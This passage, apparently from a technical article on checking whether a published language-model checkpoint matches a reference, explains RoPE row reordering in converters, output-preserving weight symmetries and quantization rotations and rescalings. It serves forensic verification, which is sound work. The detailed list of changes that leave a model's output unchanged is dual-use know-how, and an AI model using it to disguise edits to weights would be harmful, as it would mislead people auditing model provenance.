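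Transformers has a conversion operation for this reordering, PermuteForRope, which Hugging Face lists as its own reverse. Hugging Face's *Custom Layers and Utilities* describes only the conversion from the complex-number format to the split one. Repeating that conversion on saving would scramble Q and K at any usual head size, but an operation could keep its name and run the other way, so the listing doesn't establish what the code does. The code also changed in version 5.22.0, released on 29 October 2026, which lets PermuteForRope act on single tensors during renaming, according to Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Anyone who relies on the operation should first run a round trip with serial numbers on the installed version.

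### The number of heads for K

The formula needs the number of heads in the matrix it reorders, which under grouped-query attention is h for Q but j for K. Suppose a model has two query heads and one key head, each of size 8. K has eight rows, and the correct half-split order is [0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5, 7]. A converter that used the query head count would treat K as two heads of four rows and produce [0, 2, 1, 3, 4, 6, 5, 7].

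The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has a d of 8,192, with 64 query heads and 8 key heads, so K has 1,024 rows. A converter that used 64 as the number of heads for K would reorder rows within blocks of 16 instead of 128. Seven-eighths of the rows would be in the wrong place, and the norm of the difference from a correctly converted K would be about 132% of K's norm.

The code in the forum thread assumes that every matrix has as many rows as columns, so it would stop with an error on this K. llama.cpp's function takes the number of rows from the matrix itself, so it would run without an error even if given the number of query heads. It therefore has to substitute the number of key heads whenever the two numbers differ. The 70B model is a poor test of that substitution because it has 8 key heads and also 64/8 = 8 query heads per key head. A program that confused these two quantities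 would still convert this model correctly, but it would fail on a model with 32 query heads and 8 key heads.

A missing configuration file can lead to the same mistake, because llama.cpp's older converter then defaults to a head size of 128 and to equal numbers of key and query heads. The equal head count is wrong for every model with grouped-query attention.

### Biases, scales and partly rotated heads

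Some models add a bias vector to each query and key. Entry t of the bias applies to the same coordinate as row t of the matrix, so the bias and the rows must be reordered in the same way. The converter in Cerebras' *Source code for common.pytorch.model_utils.checkpoint_converters.llama* has a separate branch for these one-dimensional tensors. If a model normalizes its queries and keys before RoPE and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, the gains must be reordered to match too.

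Cerebras' code also handles models that rotate only part of each head, reordering the rotated coordinates and leaving the rest in place. If RoPE rotated only the first four coordinates of an eight-coordinate head, the order would be [0, 2, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7], and the formula's c would be 4 rather than 8.

A converter that reorders the rows of a quantized tensor must reorder the tensor of scales to match. Many formats store small integers with one scale for each short block of weights in a row, and the program multiplies the two to recover approximate weights. If the converter moved only the integers, each displaced row would get another row's scales. A row of integers (2, −1) with a scale of 0.5 stands for (1, −0.5), but with a neighbor's scale of 0.1 it would become (0.2, −0.1). Moving both the integers and the scales requires no arithmetic, so the reordering adds no rounding error. A single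 scale for the whole tensor can stay as it is.

### Two repairs to llama.cpp

llama.cpp's developers have had to repair this part of their converter at least twice. In July 2023, shortly after the release of Llama 2, mj-shifu (2023), in *convert.py : Update to support 70B HF format model files*, fixed the conversion of the 70B model from Hugging Face's format. One of the three commits has the title "shorten and simplify permute", so the repair involved the reordering function, and the 70B model is the one in which Q and K need different head counts.

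The other repair dates from around the start of May 2026 and concerns NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA. llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path* fixes a converter that reordered Q and K in ordinary 16-bit files but wrote NVFP4 weights through a separate function that skipped this step. The resulting models produced gibberish. The fix reorders both the packed 4-bit weights and their block scales. On TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity from 4,419 to 43.9, close to the 44.0 of a version converted via 16-bit weights. ALIA, a 40-billion-parameter model, wrote coherent Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician after the fix. The converter's classes for Mistral, Granite and Llama 4 models inherit the fix.

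A diff that ignored the row reordering would have made the broken NVFP4 files look better than the correct ones. The faulty converter left the rows in Hugging Face's order, so a broken file's Q and K would line up with the Hugging Face original, while those in a correctly converted file would differ from it by about 140%.

The wrong order doesn't always produce obvious nonsense. In the thread that reminisce started, another user changed Transformers to rotate interleaved pairs, left CodeLlama-7b's half-split weights unchanged, and asked for a function that pings a server with increasing delays. The altered model still wrote recognizable Python, but its code never waited between attempts, and one of its functions only called itself. The unaltered model's code doubled the delay after each failure. This was only one prompt, so it is little evidence of the average loss of quality. The output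 was probably still recognizable because CodeLlama's slower pairs hardly rotate over short distances. With a RoPE base of 1,000,000 and a head size of 128, half of the pairs turn by at most 0.1 radians over 100 tokens, so rotating the wrong coordinates together does little harm for those pairs.

These reports show that converters do skip the reordering, and that a model with the wrong order can still look partly competent. They don't show how common such files are, because people report only the failures they notice, and neither llama.cpp repair came with a count of affected uploads. Files converted before a fix also stay wrong until someone converts them again.

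### Recognizing the reordering in a diff

The pattern to look for is a large difference in Q and K while V and O match exactly, along with the rest of the layer. Within each head, the first and last rows of Q and K should also match, because the permutation never moves them. The positions of these unchanged rows show what block size the converter used. For the 70B Llama 2 model, with V and O matching throughout, the possibilities include:

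| Unchanged rows in Q | Unchanged rows in K | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 127, 128, 255, … | 0, 127, 128, 255, … | Both reordered with the right head counts |
| 0, 127, 128, 255, … | 0, 15, 16, 31, … | K reordered with the query head count |
| All | All | No reordering, an error if the two programs expect different orders |

A further check is to compute the norm of every row, sort the norms within each head, and compare the sorted lists from the two checkpoints. Reordering rows within a head doesn't change these lists, so they should agree exactly for an unrounded copy. With rounding, they agree only approximately, and V and O no longer match exactly either. In a MaxText copy, dividing Q by √c makes all its sorted norms smaller by that factor, while those for K agree.

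Some models also have layers that don't need this reordering. Flint, a mixture-of-experts model added to Transformers in October 2026, uses RoPE in most of its layers and no position encoding in the rest. In the layers without RoPE, the order of a head's coordinates doesn't matter as long as Q and K share it, so a correct converter may leave the Q and K rows in their original order.

Matching norms only suggest a reordering, since swapping two rows of a key head or reversing the sign of one would also leave the norms unchanged. To rule out such changes, the checker has to apply the specific inverse that the two programs call for, then subtract one tensor from the other. If someone had swapped two key rows, only those two rows would be nonzero in the difference.

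The checker shouldn't try both orders and keep whichever fits better. A file from the faulty NVFP4 converter fits better without reordering, so the checker would approve a model that outputs gibberish.

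## Which weight changes leave a transformer's output unchanged

Many weight changes preserve a transformer's output without any change to the program that runs it, unlike the row reordering for RoPE. These changes make up T in θ′ = L(T(θ)) + Δ + ε. A checker needs an accurate list of them, because it will flag harmless copies as edited if the list is incomplete and miss real edits if the list includes changes that alter the output.

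Most of the proofs use the fact that multiplying one tensor by an invertible matrix and the next tensor by that matrix's inverse leaves the output unchanged, provided that any operation between the two commutes with the matrix.

### Feed-forward neurons

For any permutation matrix P, a converter can reorder the m neurons of a feed-forward block, D(s(Gu) ⊙ Uu), by setting

**G′ = PG, U′ = PU, D′ = DPᵀ**

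As in the two-neuron network, Pᵀ cancels P because both s and ⊙ act on each neuron separately. If G and U have biases, their entries must be permuted in the same way as the rows. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons inside each expert have this same symmetry. Reordering whole experts also leaves the output unchanged if the router's rows are reordered to match.

A converter can also multiply row i of U by any nonzero number a and divide column i of D by a. Scaling the row multiplies the neuron's value, s(Gᵢu)·(Uᵢu), by a, and scaling the column cancels that factor. With a = −1, the row and the column both change sign.

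Scaling a row of G doesn't work in Llama or Qwen models because their s is SiLU, s(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and s(2z) is not 2s(z). Many older networks use ReLU, the function in the two-neuron network, which satisfies s(cz) = c·s(z) for any positive c. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this rule and similar ones for other functions.

Rotating the neurons into one another changes the output for a similar reason: applying s to a mixture of neurons doesn't give the same mixture of their s values. Bento and Seabra (2026) show in *Gauge Quant* that D can absorb one half of such a rotation, but the program then has to perform the other half every time it runs the block, so a file made for an ordinary program can't contain such a rotation.

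### Attention heads

Qₐ denotes the c rows of Q that belong to query head a, and Oₐ denotes the c columns of O that multiply that head's output. The attention block sums the contributions of all the heads, and the order of a sum doesn't matter. If every query head has its own key and value head, the heads can therefore be in any order, as long as each head's rows in Q, K and V move together with its columns in O.

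Grouped-query attention restricts this reordering, because the program pairs query heads with key heads by position. A converter can reorder whole groups, which moves blocks in all four matrices. It can also reorder the n query heads within a group, which changes only Q and O. But it can't move a single query head into another group, because the head would then use the wrong keys and values. With j groups, this leaves j!·(n!)ʲ possible orders. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads in 8 groups of 4, so each layer has 8!·(4!)⁸, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁵, possible orders, compared with about 2.6 × 10³⁵ for 32 independent heads.

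Published lists can be narrower than this. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, a paper on tracing copied models, Zhang and Goldstein (2026) give a formula that applies the same internal reordering to every group, which covers only 8!·4! = 967,680 of the orders in a Llama 3 8B layer. They don't claim to list every possible change, and a checker who treated the formula as complete would reject nearly all valid reorderings.

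### Values and outputs

For each value head i, a converter can choose any invertible c × c matrix M and set

**V′ᵢ = MVᵢ, O′ₐ = OₐM⁻¹ for every query head a in group i**

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so multiplying those vectors by an invertible matrix M multiplies the output by M, and M⁻¹ in O then cancels it. The query heads in a group share their values, so they also have to share M, as Bento and Seabra point out. Only V and O change, along with V's bias if there is one, which is also multiplied by M.

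M can be any invertible matrix, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. RoPE does not restrict M because it never rotates the values.

### Queries and keys

Without position encoding, queries and keys have the same freedom. With M⁻ᵀ for the transpose of M⁻¹, the change is

**Q′ₐ = MQₐ, K′ᵢ = M⁻ᵀKᵢ**

again with one M for each group. A query q and a key k then have the inner product (M⁻ᵀk)ᵀ(Mq) = kᵀM⁻¹Mq = kᵀq, as before. If Q and K have biases, they change in the same way as the rows.

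RoPE puts a rotation between the two matrices. If Rₜ is the rotation for two tokens a distance t apart, the score is kᵀRₜq, and the change turns it into kᵀM⁻¹RₜMq. For the score to stay the same at every distance, M has to commute with every Rₜ. This rules out most matrices. M can't mix two different coordinate pairs, because they turn at different speeds. Within a pair, the only 2 × 2 matrices that commute with rotations are those that rotate and scale:

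**[a −b; b a], with a and b not both zero**

If a pair is treated as a complex number, the converter can multiply the query's pair by any nonzero z and divide the key's pair by the complex conjugate of z. This rotates both pairs by the same angle and scales them by reciprocal factors. Fernandez and colleagues state the same restriction, and Morrow (2026) derives it in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. Morrow also counts j·c free numbers per layer under grouped-query attention, which is 8·128 = 1,024 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Without RoPE or shared key heads, there would be 64·128² = 1,048,576.

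Reversing the sign of one coordinate in both Q and K leaves the attention scores unchanged without RoPE, because the two signs cancel, but it can change them under RoPE, which rotates coordinates in pairs. For example, if the relative angle is θ, the query (1, 0) and the key (0, 1) have the score sin θ, and reversing one coordinate of the pair changes it to −sin θ. Zhang and Goldstein's formula allows an independent sign for every coordinate of a head, but under RoPE the two signs in each pair must agree. A checker who followed the formula as printed could accept a model with altered attention.

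The restriction applies only to coordinates that RoPE rotates. If a model rotates only part of each head, any invertible matrix can mix the remaining coordinates. In layers without position encoding, such as some of Flint's, any invertible matrix can mix all the coordinates in a head.

### Norm gains

The matrices that follow a norm can do the work of its gains. For any vector α without zeros, a converter can set

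**g′ = g ⊙ α, W′ = W diag(α)⁻¹**

for every matrix W that reads the norm's output. These are Q, K and V for the norm before attention, G and U (and any router) for the norm before the feed-forward block, and Z for the final norm. Each coordinate of the norm's output grows by its entry of α, and the next matrix divides by the same number. If α is 1/g, all the gains become 1. This is called folding the gains into the next matrix.

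### The residual stream

Changing the coordinates of the residual stream affects almost every tensor in the file. Once the gains are folded in, a converter can choose any orthogonal matrix Ω (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) and set

**E′ = EΩᵀ**

**W′ = WΩᵀ for Q, K, V, G, U and Z**

**W′ = ΩW for O and D**

The stream now starts as Ωx instead of x. An orthogonal matrix preserves length, so RMSNorm returns Ωu instead of u. The matrices applied to this output compute WΩᵀΩu = Wu, as before. O and D add Ω times what they used to add, so the stream enters the next block as Ω times its old value. The same happens in every later block, and Z cancels the last Ω.

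Every layer must use the same Ω because all layers add to the same stream, as *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) gives a way for each layer to have its own rotation, but it requires an extra rotation on the path that carries x past each block, which standard models don't have. Ω must also be orthogonal, not just invertible, because Zhang and Goldstein prove that only orthogonal matrices commute with RMSNorm. RMSNorm's output always has the same length, so a matrix that commutes with it has to preserve length.

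If the gains stay in the norm, far fewer choices of Ω work. The new norm must return Ω times the old output, which requires diag(g′)Ω = Ω diag(g). Entry by entry, this means g′ₚΩₚᵣ = Ωₚᵣgᵣ, so Ωₚᵣ can be nonzero only where g′ₚ = gᵣ. When all the gains in g differ, each row of Ω has exactly one nonzero entry, which must be 1 or −1. Ω is then a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and flips the signs of some. The gains move with their coordinates but keep their signs.

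*Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves this for whole models, where two coordinates can mix only if their gains are equal in every norm. In five public checkpoints, some layers had up to 345 coordinates with tied gains, but no two coordinates were tied in every norm. Sweeney also applied random permitted changes to seven models, and no logit moved by more than 1.28 × 10⁻⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic.

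Gains that all equal 1 therefore suggest that someone may have rotated the stream, but ordinary-looking gains don't rule it out. A converter could fold the gains into the matrices, rotate the stream, and then factor arbitrary new gains back out.

### A theorem for one attention layer

These proofs show that each change leaves the output unchanged, but not that the list is complete. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is complete for a single attention layer with RoPE. If two such layers give the same output for every input sequence, they have the same number of heads, and one can be turned into the other by permuting heads, placing an invertible matrix between V and O in each head, and rotating and scaling the query-key pairs.

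The theorem has two conditions, both of which apply to each of the layers:

1. Every head's blocks of Q, K, V and O have rank c, the highest possible.
2. No head's score matrix KᵀRₜQ is zero at any distance t, and no two heads have the same score matrices at all distances. At distance zero, only the symmetric part of the matrix counts, because a token's score with itself is uᵀKᵀQu.

Weights that satisfy such conditions are called generic. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy them with probability 1.

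The proof subtracts one layer from the other, giving a layer that has twice as many heads and always outputs zero. Tran and colleagues show that heads with different score matrices can't cancel each other. Each head of one layer must therefore match a head in the other that has the same score matrices and the same product of O and V. Because the rank condition makes the factorizations full-rank, two factorizations of the same product can differ only by an invertible matrix inserted between the factors. On the query-key side, this matrix must also commute with the rotations.

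The theorem assumes that each query head has its own key and value head, but it extends to grouped-query attention if each shared head is copied once for every query head that uses it. The copies must stay identical for the result to fit the grouped format, so all query heads in a group must use the same matrices. Heads can then change groups only if two key heads, and their corresponding value heads, are already related by one of the allowed matrices, which is not the case for generic weights.

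*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) contains the corresponding theorem for attention without position encoding, where any invertible matrix can also be inserted between Q and K. In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (2026), Wang and Wang reached the same conclusions for attention with and without RoPE and tested them on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Permitted changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other changes caused large errors.

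### Counting the freedom in Llama 3 8B

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, a d of 4,096, 32 query heads, 8 key heads, heads of width 128, and 14,336 feed-forward neurons per layer. Its embedding and unembedding are separate tensors. A converter can choose this many numbers freely:

| Change | Formula | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the residual stream | d(d − 1)/2 | 8,386,560 |
| Matrices between V and O | 32·j·c² | 4,194,304 |
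| Scaling U against D | 32·m | 458,752 |
| Norm gains | (2·32 + 1)·d | 266,240 |
| Query-key pairs | 32·j·c | 32,768 |
| Total | | 13,338,624 |

Each layer also has 14,336! equivalent neuron orders, a number with more than 53,000 digits, and 4.4 × 10¹⁵ equivalent head orders. The rotations already include permutations of the residual stream.

The total is only about 0.17% of the model's 8.03 billion parameters, yet a single rotation of the stream can change every large matrix in the file. If someone made a small edit in a random direction, choosing the best-fitting T would absorb about 0.17% of the edit's squared size on average and leave the rest visible to the checker. The absorbed part would have almost no effect on the output.

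Two other changes almost leave the output unchanged. If a converter multiplies everything that goes into the residual stream by the same factor, RMSNorm removes that factor, but not exactly, because the code adds a small constant to the mean square before taking the root. The converter could also add the same vector to every row of Z. This shifts all the logits by the same amount, so the next-token probabilities stay the same, as Zhao and colleagues note, but a test that compares logits would fail. If only the probabilities mattered, this change would add another 4,096 free numbers.

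### Architectures with a different list

*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) names LayerNorm, biases and parameter tying as features that reduce a transformer's exact symmetries. Some of these features also add new symmetries.

**Biases** added to the residual stream are multiplied by Ω, while those added after a matrix that takes the stream as input stay the same. Attention weights sum to one, so a value bias, like an output bias, adds the same vector for every token. Morrow shows that only their combined effect matters, so a converter can move a constant from one to the other. Morrow also proves that a key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query. This proof doesn't carry over to RoPE, where the added amount depends on the distance between the tokens. Qwen2.5 uses RoPE and has key biases, so a checker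 can't ignore changes to its key biases.

**Query-key normalization** rules out most of the joint changes to Q and K that would otherwise leave the output unchanged. Qwen3 applies RMSNorm to each query and key head before RoPE, with one set of gains for all the query heads in a layer and another for the key heads. Rotating a coordinate pair no longer works unless its two gains are equal, but a converter can still reverse the signs of both coordinates throughout a group. Because the norm discards the length of each query and key, multiplying all the rows of one head in Q or K by the same positive number affects the output only through the small constant in the norm. A converter can also double both query gains of a pair if it halves both key gains.

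**LayerNorm**, which older models such as GPT-2 use, subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling them. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* explains that a rotation of the stream must therefore keep the all-ones vector fixed. At d = 4,096, this removes only 4,095 of the 8.4 million dimensions in the space of rotations. Sweeney shows that if the gains stay in place, only permutations and a single sign change for the whole stream remain. Giving GPT-2's coordinates independent signs produced an error of 105.8, about a million times the error from the permitted changes.

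Because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, a converter can add any constant to all the entries in a column of O or D without changing the output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses this to convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm. The conversion removes the mean from everything the model adds to the stream and folds the norm's gains and biases into the next matrices. Any rotation of the stream then leaves the output unchanged again, but the program must use RMSNorm, and the next matrices need biases to hold those from the norm.

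**Tied embeddings** have a much larger effect. Many small models use the same tensor for E and Z, so folding the final norm's gains into Z would also change E. The gains must therefore stay in the norm, and even one norm with distinct gains limits Ω to signed permutations. A tied model's stream can be rotated only if the converter stores E and Z separately.

**Norms after a block**, such as Gemma 3's extra norm after attention, have the same effect. The converter can't fold the Gemma norm's gains into a matrix because none comes between them and the residual stream.

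### Changes outside the general list

The theorem on attention covers one layer at a time, but a checker has to compare whole networks. Rotating the residual stream changes the function each attention layer computes, because its inputs and outputs have new coordinates, but leaves the network's output unchanged. Someone who applied the theorem layer by layer would therefore conclude that a rotated copy was a different model. Wang and Wang describe the full model's symmetries as a product of separate groups for each layer, which leaves out changes that all layers share, such as this rotation. According to Tran and colleagues, no complete description is known of the symmetries of a deep network's layers taken together.

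The theorem also requires equal outputs for every possible sequence of vectors. A layer in a real model receives only the vectors that earlier layers can produce from actual tokens, so two layers could differ on other inputs without changing the model's output. The theorem's formula also lets every token attend to every other, while a language model's tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier ones.

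Special weights allow still more changes, which depend on the particular numbers in the file:

- **Dead neurons.** If a neuron's column in D is zero, its rows in G and U can contain anything. In Llama 3 8B, that is 8,192 free numbers per dead neuron.
- **Duplicated neurons.** If several neurons have the same row in G, any invertible matrix can mix their rows in U, as long as its inverse mixes their columns in D. The shared factor s(Gᵢu) comes out of the sum, and the two matrices cancel. Zhang and Goldstein mention shared input weights as a case with extra freedom.
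- **Low rank.** If a value head has rank r instead of c, its values never leave an r-dimensional space, and a converter can change what Oₐ does outside it. This frees d(c − r) numbers for each query head that uses those values.
- **Heads with the same scores.** If two query heads in a group have identical rows in Q, they produce identical outputs, so only the sum of their blocks in O matters.

Other weight changes that preserve the output are harder to spot. SiLU satisfies s(z) − s(−z) = z. Suppose that two neurons have opposite rows w and −w in G, the same row v in U, and opposite columns p and −p in D. Together they add p·(w·u)·(v·u) to the stream. Swapping w and v doesn't change this sum, so a converter could put v and −v in G and w in U without changing the output, an exchange that no permutation or scaling of neurons can produce.

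ReLU networks can have many such hidden symmetries. Zhao and colleagues review experiments in which networks with wider layers were more likely to be free of them, and deeper networks were less likely to be. Modern transformers are both wide and deep, and they don't use ReLU, so these results give little idea of how common hidden symmetries are in language models.

Developers sometimes create special weights on purpose, so it is not very reassuring that random weights would almost never be special. Pruning can set whole neurons or heads to zero. Upcycling, which builds a mixture-of-experts model from a smaller model, can start with several copies of the same feed-forward block. Nearly special weights also matter. If a neuron's column in D is tiny but not zero, its rows in G and U can change a lot with very little effect on the output.

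When a difference remains in one neuron or head after matching, the checker should look for zeros, duplicates and low rank there. For example, if the neuron's column in D is zero in both files, the difference in its other weights can't affect the output.

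## Rotation, rescaling and reordering by quantization tools

Many quantization tools rotate, rescale or reorder a model's weights before rounding them so that the rounding does less damage. The resulting copy can differ from the reference in nearly every entry, so a large diff doesn't prove that the publisher had bad intent.

The gain in accuracy can be large. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026), which surveys 43 such methods, quotes a comparison on Llama 2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations (the vectors that pass through the model). Perplexity was 5.47 without quantization, 83.12 with rescaling alone, and 8.56 with a rotation and the same rounding method.

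Jokar also checked which public 4-bit releases contain these changes. Qwen3-32B-AWQ has rescaled weights, and Meta released one model twice at the same precision, once with learned rotations and once without. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's 4-bit model have none of these changes. So if someone claims to have only repacked gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's quantization can't explain a difference as large as a rotation would produce.

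### Rotating the residual stream and the heads

When a group of quantized numbers shares a scale, the largest number usually sets it. Suppose a group holds (8, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and the integers run from −7 to 7. The step between neighboring values is 8/7, or about 1.14, so the three small numbers round to zero.

The entries of a Hadamard matrix differ only in sign. One 4 × 4 example has rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). Divided by 2, it turns the group into (4.25, 3.25, 4.25, 4.25). The step falls to 0.61, and the norm of the rounding error falls from 0.87 to 0.21. Rotating back doesn't change that norm.

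QuaRot, a method from 2024, applies Hadamard matrices with random signs throughout a transformer. SpinQuant learns some of the rotations instead. Current tools use SpinQuant's names for the four places where a rotation can go:

| Rotation | What it rotates | Stored tensors that change | Work at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Residual stream | All large matrices and the norm gains | None |
| R2 | Values within each head | V, O | None |
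| R3 | Queries and keys, after RoPE | None | Rotate both |
| R4 | Neuron values entering D | D | Rotate the neuron values |

LLM Compressor, a quantization library from the project behind the model-serving program vLLM, can apply all four. According to LLM Compressor's *llmcompressor.modifiers.transform.spinquant.base*, it normalizes the embeddings, folds the norm gains into the next matrices, multiplies R1 and R2 into the weights, and adds R3 and R4 as extra steps for the running model. With R₂ acting on each head separately, the matrices that take part in two rotations become

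**V′ = R₂VR₁ᵀ, O′ = R₁OR₂ᵀ, D′ = R₁DR₄ᵀ**

The checker should look up what "normalize" means in the installed version of the tool. If it subtracts the mean from each row of E, a LayerNorm model's output stays the same, but an RMSNorm model's output changes.

R3 cancels in the inner product of a query and a key, so a program that skips it still computes the same attention scores in exact arithmetic. *ConQuR* (2026), a newer method that learns R1 and R2, uses R3 only to make stored keys easier to quantize. As Jokar notes, llama.cpp also rotates its stored keys and values while a model runs. This does not change the weight file. But D already contains the inverse of R4, so a program that skips R4 gives D the wrong input.

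Some tools instead give each matrix its own rotation and undo it at run time. *support hadamard transform for mxfp4 with rtn or autoround method* (lkk12014402, 2026) proposes this for AutoRound, Intel's quantization tool. The file holds WHᵀ, and the program multiplies it by Hx. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the score on a test of school mathematics from 64.0% to 66.3%. The extra computation can take little time. In a benchmark in vLLM's *Applying Transforms to Improve Quantization Accuracy*, a fast Hadamard routine raised a quantized model's latency from 0.440 to 0.449 seconds.

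Knowing that a tool used a Hadamard matrix may not be enough to rebuild the matrix, because the block size can vary. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) describes both full-width rotations and rotations that mix coordinates only within blocks of 16 or 32. Some widths force a tool to use blocks. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that QuaRot's construction splits one model's vectors into 19 blocks of 512, and that 10 of 42 popular models have at least one width that the construction can't rotate as a single block.

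With newer methods, a single rotation may also not account for all the changes in a file. Bento and Seabra mention ReSpinQuant, a 2026 method with a separate rotation for each layer. Their own GaugeQuant folds a rotation into V and O and uses blocks of 64 before D, which adds 3.2 to 5.1% to the running time of a feed-forward block. It also trains the model's ordinary weights, on about 4 million tokens in their experiments, so undoing the rotation would still leave the effects of a fine-tune.

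### Moving scales between neighboring tensors

SmoothQuant and AWQ multiply some columns of a matrix and divide the tensor before it by the same factors. SmoothQuant does this to shrink extreme activations. AWQ does it to protect the weights that matter most, since enlarging a column before rounding reduces its relative error.

For example, a norm with gains g could feed a matrix W with two rows. The tool multiplies the first column of W by 4 and the second by 0.5, and divides the two gains by the same numbers:

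| Tensor | Before | After | Diff as a share of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 77% |
| First row of W | (4, 1) | (16, 0.5) | 291% |
| Second row of W | (−2, 3) | (−8, 1.5) | 172% |

All six numbers have changed. If the norm's output before the gains is (1, 1), the original computes 4·2 + 1·0.5 = 8.5 and −2·2 + 3·0.5 = −2.5. The new version computes 16·0.5 + 0.5·1 = 8.5 and −8·0.5 + 1.5·1 = −2.5. The outputs match for any input, because multiplying each column of W by its gain gives the rows (8, 0.5) and (−4, 1.5) in both versions.

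In a real model, these scales pass from the norm before attention to Q, K and V together. According to vLLM's *llmcompressor.modifiers.transform*, LLM Compressor's version of AWQ finds them by running a small set of calibration texts through the model, recording the activations, and trying 20 settings by default for each group of matrices. It then applies the best scales to the weights. The tool can also move scales between U and D. It does all of this before saving the model, so the program that runs the model needs no extra step.

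Quantization tools often keep norm gains at 16 bits when they reduce the large matrices to 4 bits. The checker can then recover the scales, up to rounding, by dividing the reference's gains by the candidate's. This doesn't work for scales between U and D, because the tool has usually quantized both tensors.

### Reordering columns and channels

GPTQ rounds a matrix one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. With the activation order option, it starts with the columns that receive the largest inputs. The columns in a group, which share a scale, may then no longer be adjacent, so GPTQ files often keep the columns in their original order and include an index, `g_idx`, that gives each column's group.

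Suppose there are four columns in groups of two, and GPTQ processes them in the order 2, 0, 3, 1. Columns 2 and 0 form group 0, and columns 3 and 1 form group 1, so the index is [0, 1, 0, 1]. A checker who assumed [0, 0, 1, 1] would decode columns 1 and 2 with the wrong scales and mistake the resulting differences for an edit. Some versions keep the original groups and change only the order of rounding, so there is nothing to undo. If a tool physically sorts the columns, however, the program must sort the inputs to match, or the tool must reorder the previous tensor.

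Pruning can reorder columns too. Some hardware runs faster if at most two of every four adjacent weights are nonzero. In the row (8, 7, 6, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 5), keeping the two largest numbers in each group retains 21 out of a total of 30. Swapping the third and fifth columns first gives (8, 7, 1, 1 | 6, 1, 1, 5), which retains 26. If the matrix is D, the tool can make the same swap in the rows of G and U without adding work at run time. For a matrix that reads the residual stream, it would have to reorder the whole stream. The zeros are a useful clue to the column order, because they follow the two-in-four pattern in the order the tool used, which may differ from the reference's.

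vLLM's *Saving a Compressed Model* states that LLM Compressor no longer supports this sparse format, for lack of hardware support and user interest, so a checker is more likely to meet it in older files. Reordering also survives as part of newer methods. *GyRot* (2026) moves channels with extreme values into chosen positions before a Hadamard rotation, so a checker has to undo the rotation first and the reordering second.

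### What the tools write to disk

LLM Compressor saves its compression settings in the model's config.json. It also writes a recipe, which lists the processing steps and their options, and adds it to any recipe that came with the source model (*llmcompressor.transformers.compression.compressed_tensors_utils*). Red Hat's *llm compressor 070 release recap* (2025) gives examples of the settings and recipes. The "transform_config" section lists each rotation, the layers it applies to, and whether the tool uses the matrix or its inverse there. The settings for each group of layers include a field for activation order, "actorder", but this field can't replace the index itself.

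A checker can rebuild a plain Hadamard matrix from the recipe, because the matrix depends only on its size. For a random one, the checker also needs the matrix itself, or the seed and the exact generator that produced it. LLM Compressor's documented options include the rotation type, the block size and whether to draw a new rotation for each use, but no seed.

A checkpoint is more likely to store the matrices for rotations applied during inference. *Deterministic Hadamard KQ rotation* (captainpete, 2026) adapts vLLM to a Llama 3 8B checkpoint that stores its R3 matrices beside the weights. The adapted program ignores those matrices, rebuilds the rotation from the head size, and rejects random rotation types. lkk12014402's change to AutoRound would also save the rotation matrix with each packed layer. The R1 and R2 matrices aren't needed to run the model because they are already folded into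 the weights.

A checker should treat stored rotation matrices as weights. The R3 checkpoint has one matrix for queries, A, and another for keys, B, which turn the score kᵀq into kᵀBᵀAq. If someone alters one of them, attention changes in any program that uses the stored matrices, even though Q and K match the reference exactly. The checker should therefore confirm that BᵀA is the identity.

The tool seems to keep no record of AWQ's scales outside the weights. None of the steps that vLLM lists saves the scales, and the last step clears the recorded activations. The recipe shows which tensors the tool rescaled and how it searched for the scales, but repeating the search requires the same calibration texts.

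A model may have been rotated even if its configuration doesn't record a rotation. The sample configuration in msModelSlim's *compressed-tensors 格式说明*, the format guide for a Huawei quantization tool, has an empty "transform_config". A user could rotate a model with one program, save it as an ordinary 16-bit checkpoint, and quantize it with a second program, which would record no rotation because it hadn't performed one.

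### Replaying a recorded conversion

If the record is complete, the checker can repeat the conversion on the reference, as with MaxText's scaling. This produces L(T(θ)) + ε, so any difference from θ′ must come from Δ. The checker doesn't have to trust the record, because a false one will normally fail to reproduce the file.

The best evidence on replay comes from llama.cpp, whose usual conversions don't rotate or rescale weights in these ways. Liu and Tsai could reproduce none of the common 4-bit files in their four test repositories without two settings missing from the model pages. One was the number format of each tensor. The publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision, although the label "Q4_K_M" suggests a single format. For one model, Liu and Tsai reproduced all 23 published versions using the label and the list of formats, but none using the label alone.

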